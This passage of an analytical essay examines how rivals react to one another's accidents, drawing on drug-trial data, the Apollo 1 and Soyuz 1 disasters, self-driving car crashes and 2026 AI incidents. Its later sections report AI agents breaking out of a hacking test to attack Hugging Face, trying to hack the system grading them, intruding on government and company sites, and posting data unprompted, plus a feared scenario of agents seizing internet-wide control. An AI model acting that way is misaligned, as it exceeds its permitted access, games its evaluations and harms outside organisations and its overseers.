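Similar drugs might instead fail at about the same time because each company gets bad results from its own trial. To check for this, Krieger looked only at projects too young to have finished a first phase II trial, which typically takes more than two years, and found similar results. Project closures also did not rise in the three quarters before a competitor's announcement, though they might have if bad news had been reaching all the companies at once.

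### When a company ignores the warning

Companies' responses varied with the number of competitors they had. If a company had relatively few competitors in a disease, the reduced competition made it less likely to close its project after one of them failed with a different technology. Having few competitors made less difference when the failed drug used the company's own technology. The race to build the most advanced AI has few competitors with similar methods, so reduced competition and learning from the failure could both have strong effects, but Krieger's results suggest that the effect of learning would still be stronger.

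Companies with more advanced projects were harder to discourage. Krieger found no significant response to a competitor's phase II failure among 3,195 projects in phase III, the last and largest stage of testing before approval, even when the two drugs used the same technology against the same disease. These companies already had good results from their own phase II trials and gave little weight to a failure at an earlier stage. An AI leader could reason the same way about an accident at a laggard, especially if its own systems had already passed the point at which the laggard's failed.

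But being ahead did not by itself make companies less responsive. Companies whose projects had entered phase II more than a year before the failed competitor reacted at least as strongly as those whose projects had entered later. A company seems to discount a rival's failure when its own project has passed a further test, not just because that project started first. For AI, this means that an accident at B should still worry A if A has been building systems for longer but has no better evidence that they are safe.

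Companies also reacted less to a failure when they expected more results from competitors. Krieger divided projects by whether they had more or fewer than five competitors with the same technology, the typical number. After a failure in a different disease, companies with few such competitors closed projects at an 88 percent higher rate, compared with only 16 percent for those with many. Companies with many competitors could wait for others' results before deciding. A drug company that waits for more evidence usually keeps its own trial running. If AI developers did the same after an accident, each would continue at full speed while it waited to see whether anyone else had one.

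Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have closed 129 fewer projects out of 2,550, or about 5 percent. Other projects would have lasted longer, and the companies would have spent more than $2 billion on them. The effect is modest partly because only about one project in ten had a competitor's project fail that used the same technology against the same disease. He does not establish whether the extra closures were wise, and some of the abandoned drugs might have worked.

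### What a company gives up when it stops

Closing a drug project is easier than leaving an AI race. In Krieger's data, the company behind a project had already worked on 164 projects on average, so it had other drugs to spend the money on. A developer whose business depends on its next AI model doesn't have that option.

Apart from injuries to patients, the harm from a failed drug trial also falls mainly on the company that runs it. A company that stops avoids further losses, whatever its competitors do. But in Tan's model of an AI race, a state that stops is still exposed to its rival's disaster, so it gains nothing from stopping even if it is right about the danger. Krieger's results are good evidence that competitors learn from each other's failures, but weaker evidence that AI developers would slow down, because a developer could believe the warning and still see no benefit in stopping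 alone.

His measure also counts only closures, so it does not show whether the companies that continued lowered their doses, added safety checks or hurried to take the failed competitor's place.

### Two accidents in the race to the Moon

At the start of 1967, the United States led the Soviet Union in crewed spaceflight. The Soviet Union had not launched a crew since March 1965, while NASA had flown ten crewed Gemini missions and practised the dockings and spacewalks it would need for a Moon landing. On January 27, a fire during a launch-pad rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. NASA did not fly a crew again until October 1968.

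This accident happened to the leader, so it gave the laggard a chance to catch up. Twelve weeks later, on April 23, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft. A second Soyuz was due to follow with three cosmonauts, two of whom would spacewalk to Komarov's ship. Soyuz 1 developed serious faults in orbit, and officials cancelled the second launch. Komarov died the next day when the parachute system failed.

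The spacecraft was not ready, as The Space Review's *Fifty years later* recounts. Engineers had tried to fly it three times without a crew. In November 1966, one failed to orient itself for re-entry and was lost. In December, another exploded and destroyed the launch pad. Recovery teams pulled the third out of a lake in February 1967 with a hole in its heat shield that would have killed anyone aboard.

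### Why the Soviet Union launched

The timing could suggest that Soyuz 1 was an attempt to exploit the American setback. Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* describes the new spacecraft as a way to retake the initiative while the Americans were still recovering from the fire.

But by the time of the fire, Soviet engineers had already been preparing a mission with two ships for about two years. On January 17, ten days before the fire, Komarov himself urged a quick move to crewed flights, according to notes by the chief designer, Vasily Mishin, cited in RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning*. The fire could have influenced only the later decision to skip another uncrewed test.

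The fire should have made that test easier to fit in. NASA had planned to launch Apollo 1 on February 21, but after the fire no American crew was likely to fly for months. Soviet planners who cared only about their position relative to the Americans could have used the extra time for the test.

The Soviet space program had other deadlines, however. May Day was approaching, and a crewed flight would mark it better than an uncrewed test. Communist leaders were also about to meet at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, would have liked to show them a success. At least one Russian source says that Dmitry Ustinov, the senior official in charge of the rocket industry, pressed Mishin to launch before the meeting.

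Political pressure only partly explains the decision to fly. RussianSpaceWeb cautions against the popular story that the Kremlin forced the flight on unwilling engineers and cosmonauts. When the developers of the spacecraft's systems reported on their readiness, probably on February 14, most favoured a crewed flight. Apparently only Ivan Prudnikov objected, because he was worried about the heat shield. A story that Ustinov threatened to strip Komarov of his rank and medals is hard to confirm. Mishin said in 1990 that officials had constantly hurried the engineers, but that no supervisor would have approved the flight without confidence in his own system. Mishin was defending his own decision, so his account should be read with some caution.

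The Space Review concludes that the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 mainly because of the large lead the Americans had built up in 1965 and 1966. That explanation fits the evidence better than the Apollo 1 fire does. The Soviet Union wanted a spectacular flight because it was behind, and it wanted one in April because of the calendar. The fire probably made success look more valuable, but the Soviet Union would have had much the same reasons to launch without it. If so, Soyuz 1 is better evidence that a laggard gambles when it is far behind than that it gambles because the leader has had an accident.

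### What each side learned

The Apollo 1 fire does not seem to have made the Soviet programme more careful. In March 1967, Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that the Americans had died because of unnecessary haste and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry. This was partly propaganda, but a competitor that blames a rival's accident on haste it does not share can also ignore the accident.

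The Soviets also had a technical reason to ignore the fire. It spread quickly because NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, whereas Soviet spacecraft used something close to ordinary air. In Krieger's terms, the two programmes shared a market but not a technology, and drug companies did not close more projects after a rival of that kind failed. The lesson that applied to both programmes was about the danger of rushing, and it is much easier to blame a rival for rushing than for a faulty part.

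The Soviet programme had better evidence from its own three failed tests, but some people drew the wrong conclusion from them. Kamanin wrote in his diary that the problems showed how important it was to have a pilot aboard. On March 25, he told the commission overseeing the defence industry that he had full confidence in the flight because Mishin had repeatedly vouched for the repaired heat shield.

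After Komarov's death, the Soviet Union grounded crewed Soyuz flights for 18 months while engineers rebuilt the parachute system, according to Space Odyssey Hub, a space history website. Investigators concluded that the second spacecraft had the same flaw, so cancelling its launch had probably saved three more lives. Engineers then flew the redesigned craft without crews before risking another cosmonaut. Each country stopped crewed flights for well over a year after its own accident, but the American fire did not delay Soyuz 1.

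Komarov's death harmed only the Soviet Union, which lost a cosmonaut and much of its prestige. It did not endanger any American, so NASA had no reason to talk the Soviet Union out of launching an unsafe spacecraft, or to hurry to prevent a Soviet accident. NASA would have had both reasons if a Soviet accident could also have harmed Americans. The space race is therefore a better guide to how politics and prestige can override a warning than to how rivals behave when either could destroy them both.

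### From Soyuz 1 to Apollo 8

The two accidents gave neither country much of a lead. Each halted its country's crewed flights for more than a year and a half. On October 11, 1968, Apollo 7 carried the first American crew since the fire, and Soyuz 3 carried a Soviet cosmonaut 15 days later, on October 26. If the Soviet Union had waited for a safe spacecraft in 1967, it might have flown a crew well before Apollo 7.

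By then, NASA was considering a bolder flight. It had meant to test its lunar lander in Earth orbit in December 1968, but the lander was late. In August, George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, proposed sending Apollo 8 to orbit the Moon without it. The plan was risky because no crew had yet flown on the Saturn V rocket, which had suffered engine failures and violent vibration on its previous test in April. Without the lander, the crew would also have no backup if the main engine failed in lunar orbit.

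American intelligence had warned that the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon, and in September the uncrewed Zond 5 flew around it and returned to Earth. The Soviet threat made Low's plan more attractive, but was not the only reason for it. The delay to the lander left NASA with a rocket and a spacecraft but nothing to test in December, and President Kennedy's deadline for a landing was the end of 1969. As with Soyuz 1, a competitor's progress and a fixed date both encouraged risk-taking.

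Unlike the Soviet Union, NASA required an earlier mission, Apollo 7, to show that the redesigned spacecraft worked with a crew aboard. It announced the lunar flight only in November, after Apollo 7 had succeeded. NASA still took a large risk by using a rocket that had performed badly on its last test, but its spacecraft had just flown successfully with a crew, whereas Soyuz had failed all three of its uncrewed tests.

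In November 1968, the Soviet Union flew another uncrewed craft, Zond 6, around the Moon, but the cabin lost pressure and the craft crashed on landing. This time Soviet officials did not put cosmonauts on the next flight, although a crew launched in early December could still have beaten the Americans. Apollo 8 reached lunar orbit on December 24, so the Soviet Union could no longer be first, and it never sent a crew around the Moon.

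## What AI developers and governments have done after others' accidents

Self-driving car companies resemble the developers in race models more closely than airlines or space agencies do. They compete to bring a new AI system to market, and two of them have had serious accidents in public. Since July 2026, the developers of the most advanced AI models have faced the same situation.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

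On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was far behind Waymo, Google's sister company. The New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to get its cars in Arizona to average 13 miles between interventions by human operators, while Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600.

After the crash, Uber stopped its road tests in every city, and eight days later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Uber resumed self-driving tests on public roads only in December 2018, in Pittsburgh, at low speeds, in daylight and with two employees in each car. Two years later it agreed to sell its self-driving business to a rival, Aurora. Uber had taken large risks while it was behind its rivals, but it did not do so again after the crash.

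Its competitors responded in different ways.

| Company | Response | Who decided | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Paused tests on US public roads | Toyota | The crash might affect its test drivers emotionally |
| Nvidia | Paused tests on public roads | Nvidia | To learn from the crash |
| nuTonomy and Optimus Ride | Paused tests in Boston | City officials asked them to | Caution while the city reviewed safety |
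| Waymo | Continued | Waymo | Its cars would have handled the situation |

Nvidia's pause is the clearest example of a voluntary risk effect, because the company said it wanted to learn from the crash. But Nvidia mainly sold chips to carmakers and was not trying to launch its own taxi service, so a pause hurt its business less than it would have hurt Waymo's.

Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, expressed confidence in the company's technology six days after the crash, long before investigators had explained the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 findings partly supported the view that Uber was at fault. Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving.

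Nine days after the crash, Waymo announced that it would buy up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar. A deal that large must have been in preparation before the crash, so it is evidence that Waymo did not slow down, but not that it sped up in response.

### Cruise's accident in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Two days later, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars in other states too, without an order from any regulator.

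No major competitor announced a pause. Waymo kept running its service in San Francisco, and in December 2023 published a comparison of its crash record over 7.1 million driverless miles with that of human drivers. The accident may have made officials warier of the whole industry. In February 2024, a California regulator put Waymo's request to expand on hold for further review, but approved it on March 1.

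Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 and was providing 100,000 paid rides a week by August. Cruise returned to the road with human supervision, but General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. General Motors cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. By February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week and had raised another $16 billion. Waymo had also had accidents. In January 2026, one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

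Waymo, the leader, expanded after a rival's accident. It still had reason to be careful, because a good safety record helped it win permits and customers. In most race models, precautions slow a developer down, but in a regulated market where an accident can end a company, they can also be the quickest way to grow.

Among developers, the harm also fell mostly on the one that had the accident. Cruise lost its permits and then its funding, while Waymo could keep its own passengers safe whatever Cruise did. The two cases are therefore better evidence of how developers respond to a commercial opportunity than of how they respond to a danger they all share.

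### From Grok to Hugging Face

Accidents at one developer of advanced AI models had little visible effect on the others in 2025. In July, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI released a stronger version the next day. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI's safety practices, but neither company linked a delay or a new test to the incident. Both treated the failure as mainly xAI's own, as Waymo had done with a rival's accident in 2018.

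An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 drew a much stronger reaction. The company was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. The immediate consequences were limited, and many people called the accident a "warning shot", the kind of event that Tan expects to change little by itself.

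OpenAI paused part of its development but soon recovered. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, in early September, about six weeks after disclosing the accident. A few days later, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's setback was too short to show how rivals respond to a longer lead.

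The accident's clearest effect on other developers was on what they disclosed. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists three cases:

- Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing.
- Meta said that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company.
- Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

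The cases partly shared a cause. The contractor Irregular ran the tests at Meta and Google, and its spokesperson said the Meta case involved a fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. When developers use the same contractor, one developer's accident can reveal a specific flaw in another's tests, even if their models are quite different.

There is less evidence that rivals slowed down that summer. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) thought in August that the most advanced developers were "sort of paused", though without a formal agreement. No rival is known to have stopped training a model that summer because of OpenAI's accident. A few quiet weeks could also reflect the normal gap between releases, or a White House plan to vet models before companies released them widely.

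Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI halted training again in September, within hours of disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In one case, agents posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being told to. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. It also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

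On October 9, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. No rival publicly linked a pause, a delayed release or a change in testing to this report. OpenAI, Google and Meta had already disclosed similar incidents, so they may have learned little from it.

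In these cases, the developer that had the accident usually did more to slow down than its rivals. This may be because developers learn most from their own failures, but the developer that had the accident also faces the most pressure from customers, officials and its own staff.

### A rival that treated the accident as its own

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from Krafcik's in 2018, giving OpenAI's accident as one of two reasons why the industry should slow down. He warns against dismissing it as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He argues that every developer of advanced AI should act as though the accident had been its own.

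Amodei also argues that the small amount of damage is misleading. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same goals could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

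Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees. In November it postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

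Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model is the clearest case of a developer slowing down in the months after a rival's accident, but Amodei says that no incident caused the delay. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), he describes it as a proactive step to meet a higher standard of safety. OpenAI's accident may still have contributed indirectly, since he cited it when he argued for pacing in September.

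Other causes are at least as plausible. Amodei's other reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test advanced models a week before OpenAI disclosed its accident. Lawmakers were also pressing the companies to act, and Anthropic was having incidents of its own. None of the accidents was catastrophic. Krieger could separate causes statistically using thousands of drug projects, but there were too few AI accidents to do the same here.

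Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all developers, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The wait Anthropic has accepted alone is about a sixth to a quarter as long. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step, so they may understate what Anthropic would accept alone. But the difference fits the models in which restraint disadvantages a developer much less when its rivals are under the same rule.

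Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's offer to slow down inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In that comparison, he now thinks Anthropic is proposing to slow to about 85 when it should stop the car.

### What the companies want from each other

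Most calls for restraint in 2026 were conditional. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its accident, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that it asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it.

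According to the statement, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories ask for preparation and do not call for a slower pace now. They therefore did not promise to act differently if a rival had another accident.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, but the statement fits a coordination game equally well. The difference matters because reliable verification could be enough to sustain an agreement in a coordination game, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties.

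Amodei's plan begins with verification by outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. He notes that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) lists the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX among the supporters. In a coordination game, such statements could be useful even though they aren't binding, because each company learns that its rivals say they would also prefer to slow down.

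But a company that intended to keep racing could make the same statement. According to Axios, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores posted on X that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord to slow the race either. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis suggests that a better test is whether companies let others see the capabilities they have not yet released.

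Some critics suspect that the leading developer wants a pause while it is ahead. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI commercially when Amodei made his proposal. Allyn's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports the concern that a slowdown would entrench the largest developers just as smaller ones were trying to catch up. The objection has some force because a limit on everyone's speed helps preserve the existing lead. For the same reason, a developer that is behind might reject such a limit even after an accident that frightened it.

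In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that a company can do more to improve the industry's safety practices when it leads, but that its lead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has at times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

### The condition about China

American officials and companies also make it a condition that the United States keep its lead over China, but they disagree about what that lead allows.

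After meeting Xi Jinping in September, President Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot" and would not be "putting on brakes". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had argued earlier that month that a pause was impossible because China would not pause. Tan's result that fear alone does not stop a race also assumes that the rival will not pause.

Trump's position softened somewhat in November. He told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. An accident at an American developer could therefore lead to new rules, but only if officials believed the rules would only slightly reduce the American lead over China.

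Amodei also wants to stay ahead of China and rejects a complete pause, but he thinks there is room to slow down. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as restricting exports of advanced chips. These restrictions would protect the lead while American developers slowed down.

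Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, responds that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed, they would resume research but go as slowly as they could without losing to China.

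| | View of the American lead | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 2026 | Large | Keep going and preserve it |
| Bessent | A pause would let China pull ahead | Do not pause |
| Amodei | Large enough for reasonable precautions | Slow down and restrict chip exports |
| Lifland | Much shorter than the slowdown needed | Pause and seek an agreement |

Trump and Amodei agree that the lead is substantial but draw opposite conclusions from it. Their disagreement resembles the one between the models: in the "racing to the precipice" model, the leader uses its lead to take more care over safety, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lead is more valuable and so harder to give up. An accident that set Chinese developers back would widen the lead but wouldn't settle that disagreement. It would provide some extra time, but probably not the years Lifland thinks are necessary.

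### Whether a government would hear of a rival's accident

A rival's accident can change a competitor's incentives only if the competitor learns about it. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to share information about AI dangers, and the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel could help because, even in open societies, accidents have come to light slowly and partly by chance.

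Google's hacks in May became public after a newspaper asked about them. On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that held health statistics. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. Hugging Face announced the July attack five days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible. In September, a senior OpenAI official told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, and that other companies also lacked one.

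A hotline between governments would work poorly unless developers had to report accidents to their own governments first. Each government would also have to be willing to admit a failure to its main competitor.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the technology is dangerous and gives a Chinese developer a 20 percent chance of a serious accident each year. If the United States hears of only one such accident in ten, it has a 10 percent chance of getting at least one warning in five years. If the channel raises that to nine in ten, the chance is 63 percent. With the channel, a year without a report would also be stronger evidence that the technology is safe.

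The channel could also change the lead effect, because a government that learned of an accident might also learn that its rival had stopped work. In Tan's model, greater fear can make a leader wait only in this situation.

But a report could reveal how advanced a developer's AI is. The confidential channel in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* keeps warnings away from competitors, whereas a hotline between Washington and Beijing would send them to a rival. Each government would therefore have a reason to report an accident's cause and possible effects but leave out what the system could do.

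Governments would probably be most willing to report accidents that had affected another country. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, officials in Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack, much as Hugging Face believed it was the victim of a crime before it learned that the attack on it had come from a test. The United States would therefore have a strong interest in explaining what had happened. American developers could learn just as much from an accident inside a Chinese laboratory that harmed nobody abroad, but China would have far less reason to mention it.
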